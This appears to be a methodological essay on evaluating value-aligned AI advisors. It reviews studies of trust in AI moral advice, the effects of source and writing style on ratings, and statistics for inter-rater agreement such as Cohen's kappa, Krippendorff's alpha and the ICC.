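Participants never said what they would do in the dilemmas. Park and colleagues inferred each person's favoured decision from whichever of two values scored higher on the questionnaire, and they acknowledge that people's real decisions could differ. Participants could have always chosen an advisor who agreed with their own decision, because the result would look the same if that decision matched the inferred one only 60% of the time.

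One dilemma shows how easily the inference can go wrong. A pianist's friend asks her to play at a charity event for free, though the friend is paying the other performers and the event clashes with a paid concert. If the pianist ranks benevolence above achievement, the method treats playing for free as her preferred decision. But plenty of kind people would ask for a fee, and the reasons-only advisor recommended asking for one, on the grounds that honesty now would prevent resentment later.

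The problem probably affects much of the data. Of the 121 participants, 107 (88%) put concern for others above personal success and power. In the four dilemmas that tested this priority, the reasons-only advisor therefore usually recommended the more self-interested option and gave an unselfish reason for it. The advisor's lead was larger in these dilemmas than in the four that set independence against conformity or security. Some participants may have welcomed a principled case for what they already wanted to do, and others may have overstated their unselfishness on the questionnaire.

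Park and colleagues suggest instead that people seek advice partly to consider alternatives, so someone who already leans towards going to the party may learn more from a good argument for staying at home. This is plausible, but participants' explanations of their overall favourite give it little support. Of the 95 explanations analysed, 31 cited a match with the participant's own views, and these were spread fairly evenly across the three advisors. Another 18 cited the advisor's balance or fairness, but only five of these were for the reasons-only advisor, compared with 11 for the decision-only one.

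### From asking for advice to letting the AI act

In the next part of the study, participants considered the same advisors for six new tasks: a conflict with someone close, a hostile comment online, an apology to a friend, a $1,000 charity donation, a choice among job candidates and the moderation of a forum. For each, they said which advisor they would consult and which they would let act for them. They could also answer "None of them", which the first part hadn't allowed. In five further cases, a friend asked for advice, and participants could write the reply themselves or let an advisor draft it.

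| Role | Chose no advisor | Full-match lead over reasons-only, among those choosing an advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | 12% | 6.7 points |
| Draft a message | 27% | 8.9 points |
| Act | 38% | 1.6 points |

The study's clearest result is that refusals rose by 26 points (95% interval 20 to 32) from consulting an advisor to letting one act. Both questions concerned the same six tasks, so a change of subject can't explain the increase. The middle figure, for drafting, is harder to compare because the drafting tasks were different. People refused to let an advisor act about as often for personal messages (37%) as for decisions affecting others, such as choosing job candidates (40%).

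Participants with clearer priorities were also more reluctant to use the AI for some roles. Among the third whose competing values differed most in strength, 41% refused a draft from the AI, compared with 16% of the third whose values differed least. Refusals to let the AI act were high in all three groups and were not significantly related to the size of these differences. An evaluator might have expected adaptation to appeal most to participants with clear priorities, because their profiles give the clearest guidance about what to recommend.

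Across the new tasks, the balance between the full-match and reasons-only advisors shifted by 12.9 points towards the full match. Park and colleagues suggest that decisions may matter more to people once an AI has more control. If so, the full-match advisor's lead should have been largest among people who let an advisor act, but it was smallest there, and the three advisors had almost equal shares. None of the leads in the table was statistically significant on its own, so these data show a change from the first part but not that more control caused it. Participants also had to choose without seeing what the advisors would do in the new tasks.

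Refusals also matter for the medics' results, because an AI could win 85% of forced choices against a baseline even if many medics would decline to use it.

### Why the two sets of results differ

The studies asked different people different questions, and they also meant different things by alignment.

| Study | What counted as alignment | What the AI was compared with | What assessors judged |
|---|---|---|---|
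| McVay and colleagues | Similar triage decisions | An unadapted or misaligned AI | Trust and delegation |
| Smith and colleagues | The same choice in a parallel scenario | The same AI making the opposite choice | Trust |
| Park and colleagues | A decision or reasons favoured by questionnaire scores | Other advisors that matched at least partly | Whom to ask, then whom to use |

The studies' different definitions of alignment probably explain the most about why their results differ. McVay and colleagues compared the AI's triage decisions with decisions the medic had made in similar scenarios, so a medic who preferred the aligned AI was choosing one that did roughly what she would do. They also found that the assessment predicted medics' behaviour in a freer virtual-reality exercise, including the order in which they treated patients. Park and colleagues used a general questionnaire to align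 advice on a particular decision about a party or a concert, but questionnaire scores are a weak guide to how people react to particular advice. Their decision-aligned advisors may often have recommended something the participant wouldn't have done.

Smith and colleagues' pilot supports this explanation. Its participants were civilians recruited online, more like Park and colleagues' sample than army medics, yet they trusted a decision-maker more when its choice matched theirs. But the pilot also involved triage, so the task could still explain part of the difference.

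The studies also offered different alternatives. The medics could reject a baseline that had no information about their attributes. Participants in Park and colleagues' study couldn't, because every advisor used the participant's profile and matched the decision, the reasons or both. That study therefore can't show whether people prefer adapted advice to ordinary advice, and it doesn't contradict the medics' preference for an aligned AI over a baseline.

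In the new tasks in Park and colleagues' study, decision alignment had no visible advantage when the AI would act. This is evidence against an attractive explanation based on the assessors' roles. Under that explanation, a person asking for advice can accept disagreement because she keeps control of the decision, while a medic who delegates has to live with whatever the AI decides. But the test was poor because participants, unlike the medics, couldn't see the decisions they were delegating.

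The effect of stakes is harder to assess. Triage decides who lives, while one of the everyday dilemmas was about whether to let the boss pay for dinner, but the medics' cases and the everyday dilemmas were all hypothetical. No study varied the stakes while keeping the task and the definition of alignment the same, so there is no good evidence on whether stakes matter.

An experiment could separate several of these explanations by recording Ruth's own decision about Martin days in advance, then showing her pairs of answers drawn from all four combinations of recommendation and reasons. Pairs with the same recommendation would test the effect of the reasons, and pairs with the same reasons would test the effect of the recommendation. Showing only two answers at a time would also prevent vote-splitting. For each pair, Ruth would say which AI she would ask for advice and which, if either, she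 would let decide. If she would rather ask the AI that disagrees with her but let the one that agrees decide, her preference depends on whether the AI is advising or deciding. If she picks the AI that agrees with her recorded decision for both roles, the surprising result in Park and colleagues' study probably came from inferring people's decisions from a questionnaire.

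## How source and style change the ratings

Assessors respond to an answer's style and to whether they think a person or a machine wrote it, as well as to its recommendation and the values behind it. If the treatment and control answers differ in style or apparent source, an evaluator may wrongly attribute the assessors' preference to Ruth's values. Most of the evidence comes from experiments comparing AI answers with human ones, so applying it to two answers from the same AI takes some care.

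### Moral Turing tests

In a Turing test, a judge tries to tell a computer's replies from a person's. In a moral Turing test, the replies are about right and wrong, and in a comparative version, the judge decides which reply is better. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, ran both versions with 286 US adults. The researchers asked GPT-4 and 68 undergraduates to explain why ten acts, such as robbing someone at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, were or weren't wrong, and kept the best student answer for each act. Participants compared each of these with GPT-4's answer, without knowing that a computer had written any of them. They judged each pair on ten questions, including which author was more virtuous, which was more intelligent and which answer they agreed with more, and could also state no preference.

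Across the ten pairs, the median participant picked the AI as more intelligent three more times than they picked the human. The AI's lead was two for rationality and agreement, and one for trustworthiness, fairness, virtue and being a better person. Neither author had a clear lead on compassion, emotion or bias. The researchers describe the overall effect as large because so many participants leaned the same way, but each person's preference was modest. If there are no ties, a lead of two means choosing the AI six times out of ten and the human four.

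Few of these acts were dilemmas, since almost everyone agrees that acts such as armed robbery are wrong. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) used harder cases from "The Ethicist", a New York Times advice column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. In a companion study, the AI's explanations also got slightly higher ratings than those of ordinary people.

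Both studies used models that are now old, and the style of the answers may explain some of the results. Aharoni and colleagues capped the length of GPT-4's answers, but the answers still averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students'. After learning that a computer had written one answer in each pair, 80% of participants identified it more than half the time. About 70% said the answers differed in word choice, and as many mentioned length. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the AI's higher ratings to style. Aharoni and colleagues accept that style and content may be hard to separate, because readers use the wording to judge an answer's meaning and quality.

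### Naming the source

In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) kept GPT-4's style similar to Appiah's by giving it one of his replies to imitate. They used 20 dilemmas from his column, all published after the model's release, so it couldn't have learned his answers. In a pilot study, participants who didn't know the sources rated the two kinds of advice almost equally useful. But when they had to choose, they picked the AI's advice 57% of the time.

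The researchers then randomly assigned 642 people to three conditions:

| What participants saw | What they had to choose | Chose the human |
|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | Whether to get advice from a human expert or an AI | 72.6% |
| Both answers, with their sources | The more useful answer | 53.2% |
| Both answers, without their sources | The more useful answer | 46.3% |

The fall from 73% to 53% may partly reflect a change in the question's wording, as Meincke and colleagues acknowledge, and not only people warming to AI advice once they had seen it. Someone could find the AI's answer more useful and still want to hear from a person. The last two conditions allow a cleaner comparison because they used the same answers and the same question. Between those two, naming the sources lowered preference for the AI by about 7 percentage points.

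Participants also rated each answer's usefulness from 1 to 7. Showing the sources, rather than hiding them, lowered the AI's average from about 5.05 to 4.90 and raised Appiah's from 4.94 to 5.18. The AI's drop was smaller than Appiah's gain and was not statistically significant on its own. Some of the apparent distrust of AI may be respect for a human expert.

This effect should largely cancel out if the same AI wrote both of Ruth's answers and both carry the same label. It matters when the control is a person's answer, for instance when a developer compares an adapted AI with an advice columnist. If the sources are named, the adapted AI could lose a comparison it would have won on its text alone. The evaluator can remove that bias by hiding both sources. When an AI wrote both answers, it is better to tell the assessors, because otherwise they will guess the source.

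### Guessing the source

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) studied these guesses in *A moral Turing test*, a project involving Google DeepMind. They collected decisions and written reasons for 60 scenarios from 30 people and two versions of GPT-3.5. In the main experiments, 230 other people each read about 45 of the responses. For each one, they guessed whether a human or an AI had written it, then said whether they agreed with the decision and with the reasons. They guessed correctly 64% of the time when the set included the older version's responses and 71% when it included the newer version's.

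Participants agreed more with responses written by humans on trivial matters, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. They agreed more with the AI's responses on the most emotionally difficult cases, such as pushing someone off a bridge to save five others, although this difference was clear only for the newer version of the AI. But in both trivial and difficult cases, participants agreed less with responses they believed came from an AI, regardless of who had actually written them.

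The researchers describe this as a bias against AI, but they didn't assign beliefs about the source at random, so participants may also have concluded that a machine wrote a response because they disliked it. Meincke and colleagues controlled what participants knew about the source, which makes their study better evidence that these beliefs affect judgements. The effect they found was fairly small.

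Assessors' guesses about who wrote each answer could still distort a comparison between two AI answers. Suppose the treatment answer mentions Ruth's six years working with Martin, while the control answer reads like a staff handbook. Some assessors may suspect that a person wrote the treatment answer and rate it higher for that reason. Telling them at the start that an AI wrote both answers should remove most of this advantage.

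The evaluator should also ask raters at the end whether they believed what they were told about the source, because some may doubt it even when it is true. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) truthfully told some participants that they would be chatting with another person. Only 64% of them believed afterwards that they had.

### Length, typing errors and vocabulary

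Participants in the moral Turing test tended to suspect an AI when a response was longer, and a human when it contained typing errors or words such as "I" and "my". But these features had no consistent relation to whether people agreed with a response. Length and polish may therefore affect agreement mainly by changing beliefs about the source.

Garcia and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 rewrite the older version's responses in under 120 characters, with occasional spelling mistakes, and showed them to a new group. Correct guesses fell below 60%, and participants no longer leaned towards the AI in the most difficult cases. The earlier group may have liked the longer, more polished writing, but their lean towards the older version was too slight to be sure of, and cutting a response to a sentence or two also removes some of its reasoning.

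If an adapted answer is longer than the control, assessors may rate it higher because they take length as a sign of care, or lower because they take it as a sign that a machine wrote it. Even with a common word limit, the evaluator should check that both answers give about the same number of reasons. She can measure the effect of length by including a few pairs of short and long answers that make the same recommendation for the same reasons. Typing errors matter mainly when a person wrote one of the answers, and correcting the spelling removes them.

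Vocabulary is harder to equalise. Garcia and colleagues trained a program to predict agreement from the words in each response. Words associated with weighing costs and benefits, such as "lives", "save" and "deaths", predicted disagreement, while "murder" predicted agreement. But "lives" and "deaths" appear most in scenarios about sacrificing one person for others, where most people reject the sacrifice anyway. These words may therefore accompany unpopular decisions rather than cause the disagreement.

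In the rewritten responses, participants also treated cost-benefit words as a sign of AI. Yet neither version of GPT-3.5 was more willing than people to sacrifice one person for several, and the newer version was less willing in the most difficult cases. So an AI can sound calculating without recommending the sacrifice. If Ruth's control answer describes the "costs" of Martin's conduct and her treatment answer describes the "people" it affects, assessors may react to that difference alone. An editor who doesn't know which answer is which can describe the consequences in the same terms in both, without changing either answer's reasons or recommendation.

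### Distrust of utilitarian advice

Assessors may also distrust a way of reasoning, such as utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that does the most good overall, counting everyone equally. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) tested trust in utilitarian advisors in four experiments with 2,604 people. In the first experiment, 1,008 people in Britain read advice about whether to sacrifice one person to save others. Half the recommendations were utilitarian, and each participant saw either human or AI advisors.

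People trusted AI advisors less than human ones even when both gave the same advice, according to the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*. They also trusted both kinds of advisor less when they advised harming some people for the greater good, or putting a larger number of strangers ahead of people closer to home. Participants expected AI to give utilitarian advice. Even those who agreed with an AI's decision expected to disagree with it more in future than with a human advisor.

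If Ruth reported Martin, she would be doing something close to putting strangers ahead of people closer to her. Suppose the control answer argues that his false claims take money from hundreds of employees she has never met. Many assessors would probably distrust that argument whatever their own values, so the treatment answer could win without matching Ruth in particular. The bias would go the other way for a participant whose profile favours the greater number, because the treatment answer would then make the unpopular argument.

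Swapping profiles among participants controls for a general distrust of utilitarian answers, because the distrust then lowers the ratings of treatments and shams about equally. The evaluator should also report the results for utilitarian profiles separately, because an average could hide that adaptation helps only people whose values lead to popular advice.

The distrust also depends on who makes the choice and how they present it. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* cites studies in which people found utilitarian choices more acceptable from a robot than from a human. Myers and Everett describe earlier research in which people distrusted a utilitarian less if he said the decision had been very difficult. So an AI might gain trust by adding that the choice is painful, without changing its recommendation. If one of Ruth's answers contains a sentence like that, the other should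 too.

### Higher ratings without more influence

Maier and colleagues tested whether high ratings of an AI's advice are evidence that people will act on it, using a decision about real money. Participants had a chance to win £97 in a lottery and decided in advance how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Those who had an advisor knew whether it was meant to be ChatGPT or a person.

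| | AI advisor | Human advisor | No advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating for rationality | 5.82 | 4.45 | – |
| Average rating for trustworthiness | 5.64 | 4.35 | – |
| Average rating for sycophancy | 5.68 | 4.81 | – |
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |

Sycophancy here means that the advisor agreed with the participant's initial opinion and reassured them about it. The differences in rationality and trustworthiness were nearly one standard deviation, which is very large for this kind of study. Participants also found the AI's advice more convincing, but the differences in donations were not statistically significant.

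Raters may have rewarded effort. The AI wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, about eight times as many as the human advisors, and it more often gave facts about the charity and reasons for its recommendations. The human advisors were other participants with no particular expertise. An adapted AI could also earn higher ratings than the control just by putting more effort into its answers.

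The experiment shows that a large difference in ratings can occur without a clear difference in behaviour, but it doesn't prove that advice has no effect on donations. When advisors suggested an amount, the AI suggested £36.70 on average and the humans £35.90, so even a much more persuasive AI would have pushed people towards almost the same donation. The figures are also consistent with the AI-advised group giving between about £8 less and £3 more than the human-advised group.

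Maier and colleagues also asked the model directly how much to give, and it donated the full £97 all 20 times. Its suggestions in conversation were much lower, seemingly because it adjusted to the person it was talking to. This adjustment could complicate an evaluation of adapted AI. If Ruth chats with the control AI instead of reading a single answer, she may reveal her loyalty to Martin, and the AI may adapt to it without receiving her profile. Giving the AI her profile would then look less useful than it is. Using a single written answer avoids this problem but won't show how either version behaves in a real conversation.

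*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports that trust and influence differed in the opposite direction. Participants read AI-written advice on everyday dilemmas, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human philosopher. They rated the human as more trustworthy, but the advice changed their judgements just as much when they thought it came from an AI. In another experiment, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, though absurd reasons seemed to make it less persuasive. Ruth might therefore follow an AI's advice even if its reasons mean little to her, so following the advice is poor evidence of reason alignment.

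Some ratings do seem to track influence. *What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026) also found that AI and human advice affected moral decisions about equally. In one of its four studies, people made a decision, received advice and then decided again. Those who found the advice more helpful were more likely to change their decision, although changing their minds may also have led them to rate the advice as more helpful. A helpfulness rating may therefore be a better sign of influence than a rating of the advisor's trustworthiness, but it can't replace a record of what people decide.

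An evaluator who wants to know whether the treatment has more influence than the control should record decisions before and after the advice, and include a group that gets no advice. She also shouldn't measure success only by counting changed minds. If Ruth already intends to speak to Martin, a well-matched answer from the treatment will recommend that, and her decision will stay the same. The control might persuade her to report him instead. The count would then make the control look more influential, even though the treatment did what it was supposed to do.

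### When style is part of the advice

Matching answers on length, warmth and vocabulary arguably removes things that make advice good. Ruth faces an awkward conversation with a man she has worked beside for six years, and an answer that recognises this may help her more than a colder one with the same recommendation. Clarity matters too. In four of Meincke and colleagues' dilemmas, people who had read the AI's advice favoured the AI less than people who had read no advice. These were mostly less emotional cases, such as whether to move someone's unattended beach gear, and Appiah had given clear directions where the AI was more abstract. It would be odd to call his directness a confound, since people who ask for advice usually want to know what to do.

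The best style may also depend on the dilemma. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes an experiment with a warm chatbot and a competent one. When the stakes were low, participants tended to trust the warm chatbot more. When the stakes were high, they attributed more moral agency and emotional capacity to the competent one, particularly if it recommended a hard trade-off. Rewriting every answer in one neutral style could therefore make some of the advice worse.

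Style is a confound if the evaluator wants to claim that people prefer the adapted AI because it matches their values. She then has to separate the effect of style from the effect of values, which she can do by writing each answer in both a warm and a plain version, so that some pairs differ only in their advice and others only in their warmth. If she wants to claim just that people prefer the adapted AI, its style is part of what they are choosing and should stay as it is.

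That design can also test whether warmth is part of the match, as it might be for people who value benevolence highly. Suppose a warm version gains 12 percentage points over a plain one among people who rank benevolence first, and 4 points among everyone else. The 4 points would reflect a general liking for warmth, which any AI could exploit without knowing anything about the person. The extra 8 points in the first group would suggest that warmth especially suits people with those values.

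## Measuring agreement between assessors

Even when two answers differ only in the values they express, people may disagree about which is better. An evaluator can measure how often this happens by having several assessors judge the same answers. The result is harder to interpret, because low agreement can come from careless ratings or from people wanting different things.

### Two assessors and a hundred pairs

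Suppose two assessors read the same 100 pairs of answers and pick the treatment or the control in each:

| | Second picks treatment | Second picks control |
|---|---|---|
| First picks treatment | 60 | 15 |
| First picks control | 15 | 10 |

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which they make the same choice, here 70%. But each assessor picks the treatment 75 times, so they would often coincide even if their choices were unrelated. Both would pick the treatment in 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25% of pairs and the control in 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25%, which makes 62.5% in total. Cohen's kappa measures how far the assessors get beyond this chance agreement:

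κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe) = (0.70 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.20

Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when the assessors agree completely, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Now suppose the two assessors both pick the treatment in 35 pairs, both pick the control in 35, and disagree on the other 30, with each picking the treatment in 15 of those. Raw agreement is 70% again. But each assessor now picks the treatment only half the time, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.40.

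Kappa doubles because one assessor's choice now predicts the other's better. In the first case, the second assessor picks the treatment in 75% of all pairs and in 80% of the pairs where the first assessor also picks it. Knowing that the first assessor picked the treatment raises the chance that the second did by 5 points out of a possible 25, or one-fifth. In the second case, it raises the chance from 50% to 70%, which is 20 points out of a possible 50, or two-fifths.

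The agreement that kappa subtracts is called "chance" agreement, but the term is slightly misleading. The first two assessors may each pick the treatment 75 times because they both like it, which is the result the evaluator hoped for. A kappa of 0.20 is therefore no reason to doubt that they prefer the treatment overall, but it does make their choices poor evidence about which dilemmas the treatment handles best.

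Kappa can be very low despite high raw agreement when nearly all ratings fall into one category. This is called the kappa paradox. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a paper on AI summaries of legal reasoning, ratings of a summary's form matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point, but kappa was −0.11.

A statistic called Gwet's AC1 is less sensitive to such imbalance. It uses kappa's formula but estimates chance agreement differently. With two options, chance agreement is 2p(1 − p), where p is the overall share of treatment choices. AC1 is 0.52 for the first pair of assessors and 0.40 for the second, so it reverses kappa's ranking. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, suggest reporting at least two statistics, which should point in the same direction. If they don't, as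 here, readers need the table of counts.

### Why "moderate" settles little

Many researchers translate kappa into words using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. On this scale, agreement is slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80, and almost perfect above that. Landis and Koch gave no evidence for these boundaries, and Caban (2026) argues in *Measurement Without Validity* that these boundaries have no special authority in AI evaluation.

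Researchers don't apply these labels consistently either. *Moral Safety in LLMs* calls kappas of 0.32 and 0.36 moderate, although they are fair on Landis and Koch's 1977 scale. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), two experts judged the political lean of AI responses, and their agreement was 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic. That is substantial on the 1977 scale and above the 0.6 that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives as generally acceptable for kappa, but below the researchers' own minimum of 0.67.

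Equally accurate assessors can also get different kappas. If two assessors each choose the right category 85% of the time, and their errors are random, kappa is 0.49 with two equally common categories and 0.66 with five. Raw agreement is similar in both cases (73% to 75%), but chance agreement falls from 50% with two categories to 20% with five. For reasons like this, Geijer and colleagues warn against comparing kappas between studies except in broad terms.

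Kappa is also imprecise in small samples. With 100 pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 0 to 0.4 for the first pair of assessors and from 0.2 to 0.6 for the second, so the true values could be equal. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, simulated 81 rating studies and found that intervals from a common formula often missed the true value. Bootstrap intervals did much better when each random sample kept all of an item's ratings together.

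### More assessors and finer scales

Fleiss' kappa covers three or more assessors. For each item, the analyst calculates what share of the possible pairings of assessors agree. If n assessors judge an item, and n_T pick the treatment and n_C the control, that share is:

P = [n_T(n_T − 1) + n_C(n_C − 1)] / [n(n − 1)]

When two of three assessors pick the treatment, only one of the three pairs agrees, so P is 1/3. Observed agreement is the average of P over all items. Chance agreement is the square of the overall share of treatment choices plus the square of the overall share of control choices. The rest of the calculation is the same as for Cohen's kappa. Different people can judge different items, as long as every item has the same number of assessors.

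Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Do / De

Do is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and De is the average disagreement expected by chance, when ratings are paired regardless of item. For categories, each disagreement counts as 1. For numerical scores, the analyst usually squares the difference, so 4 against 5 counts as 1 and 1 against 5 counts as 16. If Do is 1.0 and De is 2.5, alpha is 1 − 1.0/2.5 = 0.6.

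Alpha can also handle missing ratings. When Zapf and colleagues deleted half the ratings at random, alpha hardly changed. Fleiss' kappa was about a quarter too low, because it can use only items with a complete set of ratings. With complete data on unordered categories, the two statistics were practically identical.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, suits numerical scores. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, describes it as the share of variation in ratings that comes from true differences between items:

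ICC = V_answers / (V_answers + V_assessors + V_error)

Each V is a variance. Two outsiders might rate how well three answers fit Ruth, with one giving 3, 4 and 5 and the other giving 5, 6 and 7. They rank the answers identically, but the second always gives two points more. The variance is 1 between answers, 2 between assessors and 0 for error, so the ICC is 1/3. Another version of the ICC leaves out V_assessors and measures only consistency, which is perfect here. Consistency is enough for ranking the answers, but not for deciding which ones score at least 5.

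The evaluator must also say whether the ICC describes a single assessor or the average of several. *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots' Responses* sets out both calculations for three people who scored 132 chatbot answers to dental patients.

| Statistic | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Raw agreement | For any choice between categories, alongside another statistic |
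| Cohen's kappa | Two assessors judge every item |
| Weighted kappa | As above, but with ordered ratings, so near misses count as partial agreement |
| Fleiss' kappa | Three or more assessors sort items into unordered categories, with the same number of assessors per item |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of assessors and any scale, including when some ratings are missing |
| Intraclass correlation | Assessors give numerical scores |

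Caban surveyed 55 papers about evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no statistic that corrects for chance. He chose the papers to illustrate particular problems, so the true proportion could differ.

The evaluator's choices can greatly change the measured agreement. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), five people rated how far AI responses flattered or gave in to the user. The average kappa between two raters was 0.58 when the responses were sorted into sycophantic or not, but 0.21 on the original five-point scores. Fleiss' kappa for all five raters, on the responses they all judged, was 0.31. An earlier version of the paper reported 0.71 for three of the raters.

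### How much people agree on moral questions

How much assessors agree on moral tasks depends mostly on the question they are asked. *Pancasila-Dilemmas* (2026) had 185 Indonesians answer 1,834 dilemmas, five people to each, based on Pancasila, the five founding principles of the Indonesian state. *ABHBench* (2026) had three researchers score 63 options in dilemmas involving humans and androids, using set definitions of harmlessness, obedience and self-preservation.

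Other studies used tasks closer to alignment ratings. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), two annotators recorded which values appeared in 240 AI-written texts. Nie and colleagues had two people rate how well value labels fitted 290 everyday conflicts from Reddit. In *TaP* (2025), annotators gave their preferences between AI responses to 300 prompts and could declare a tie.

| Source | What people judged | Agreement |
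|---|---|---|
| *Pancasila-Dilemmas* | How to answer a value dilemma | Fleiss' κ 0.17–0.19 |
| *Moral Safety in LLMs* | Which action is preferable | Fleiss' κ 0.32 |
| Nie and colleagues | Whether a value label fits a conflict | Weighted κ about 0.70 |
| *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* | Whether a response is politically neutral | α 0.72 |
| *ABHBench* | How an option scores on set definitions | Fleiss' κ 0.80–0.94 |
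| *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* | Which values a text expresses | Cohen's κ 0.81 |
| *Moral Safety in LLMs* | Which action benefits the person described | Fleiss' κ 0.92 |
| *TaP* | Which response is better | Nearly 80% raw agreement |

These are different statistics from different studies, so small differences between them mean little. But the gap between the top two rows and the rest is too large to dismiss. People agree much less about what to do than about what a text contains or who benefits.

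*Moral Safety in LLMs* gives the best comparison because the same three annotators judged which action was preferable and who benefited in the same 100 dilemmas. Their raw agreement implies that they were unanimous about the preferable action in roughly 50 dilemmas and about who benefited in roughly 94. When they chose an action again after reading the negative consequences of each option, kappa rose only from 0.32 to 0.36, so a lack of that information wasn't the main reason they disagreed.

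The *TaP* figure is for general prompts, where one response is often clearly better. Agreement on dilemmas would probably be lower.

The closest figures for alignment ratings, 0.70 and 0.81, may also be too high for Ruth's case, because those annotators matched a text with a value, while an outsider judging an answer for her has to weigh several values against each other. Loyalty may be especially hard to judge. In *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026), 23 trained annotators labelled the moral concerns in tweets and agreed noticeably less about loyalty, authority and purity than about other concerns. Ruth's dilemma is largely about loyalty and authority, so an evaluator should check how well outsiders agree on those two before relying on their overall ratings.

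### When low agreement is accurate

We should expect assessors to agree only when they are answering the same question about the same person. A low kappa is therefore a bad sign when ten outsiders judge which answer fits Ruth, but it may reflect real differences between them when they say which answer they prefer. A minimum kappa such as 0.67 makes sense for judgments of fit but not for preferences.

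High agreement can also be misleading. In a personalised evaluation, the treatment answer may advise Ruth to speak to Martin but advise her rule-minded colleague to report him. If each prefers their treatment answer, the data will show two votes for the treatment and perfect agreement, although the two want opposite advice. To measure agreement about the advice itself, the evaluator has to give both of them the same two texts.

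Assessors may also interpret the same question differently. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that pairwise comparisons don't let people separate what they personally prefer from what they think is good for the public. Two assessors with identical values could therefore disagree. One might choose "report him" because she wants to live in a society where people report fraud, even though she would never report a friend, while the other might choose "speak to him first" because that is what he would do.

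Something similar happened in *ABHBench*. One annotator rated an android's escape through a window as disobedience to her owner. Another objected that the owner was attacking her, not giving her an order. They decided that obedience concerned only explicit commands and clear legal norms. Discussion was a good remedy because the definition was unclear. The researchers rightly calculated kappa from the ratings made before the discussion, since agreement afterwards would have been complete. For preferences, discussing until everyone agrees would be a mistake, because it would remove the differences the evaluator wants to measure.

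Some assessors may have no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers need to distinguish a lack of preference from a real difference in values before they personalise an AI. Otherwise the AI may adapt to choices that someone made more or less at random.

### Telling values from error

Comparing assessors with similar value profiles is one way to separate differences in values from error. In a hypothetical study, half the assessors put loyalty first and half put rules first. Each dilemma has a loyal answer and a rule-following answer, and the loyal one is labelled A in half the dilemmas and B in the rest. Each assessor chooses the answer that matches their values 80% of the time and mistakenly chooses the other in a random 20% of cases.

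| Who is compared | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two people from the same group | 68% | 0.36 |
| Two people from different groups | 32% | −0.36 |
| Everyone, with large groups | 50% | 0 |

Each assessor follows their own values four times out of five, even though the assessors' combined judgments look random. The 32% disagreement within each group comes from slips. In a real study, some of it would also come from differences in values that the grouping missed.

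The evaluator must form the groups from profiles measured beforehand. If she sorts assessors by the same choices she is analysing, even random choices will produce groups whose members seem to agree.

Value profiles like those of Sorensen and colleagues can also be used to test whether disagreement is stable. A profile can't predict random slips, so if it predicts someone's ratings better than the general pattern does, some of that person's disagreement with others must be stable. In Sorensen and colleagues' data on toxicity and political opinions, sorting people into eight groups worked about as well as giving everyone their own profile. On hate speech and moral judgements, groups preserved less of the useful information. The researchers couldn't tell whether they had failed to find the right groups or whether people's differences were harder to group. Either way, an evaluator shouldn't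 count on a handful of groups to explain disagreement about dilemmas.

Stable differences between assessors can reflect habits rather than values. Someone who always picks the longer answer is also easy to predict, and a researcher who builds a profile from her choices could mistake the habit for a value. A questionnaire avoids this problem because people complete it without comparing answers.

The easiest test is to keep the assessors and the answers the same and change only the question. Suppose kappa is 0.20 when people say which answer they prefer and 0.80 when they say which fits Ruth. General carelessness can't explain the low figure, because careless readers would disagree on both questions. But the fit question may be easier, so the test doesn't prove that values explain all of the difference. Showing some pairs to the same assessor again would help, since her values are unlikely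 to have changed.

### What a majority vote hides

If 65 of 100 assessors always prefer the loyal answer and 35 always prefer the rule-following one, a majority vote labels the loyal answer as better in every dilemma. An AI that always recommends loyalty then scores 100%, although it never gives the other 35 assessors the answer they prefer.

*Hidden Consensus* (2026) similarly argues that, in training, the way developers combine conflicting judgements determines which views a model can learn from. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) describes research showing that, with combined labels, a model gets the same reward for a decisive choice whether people largely agreed or were divided. It recommends publishing each annotator's preferences. HelpSteer2, a set of rated AI responses, at first included only the average of each response's ratings and later added the individual ones.

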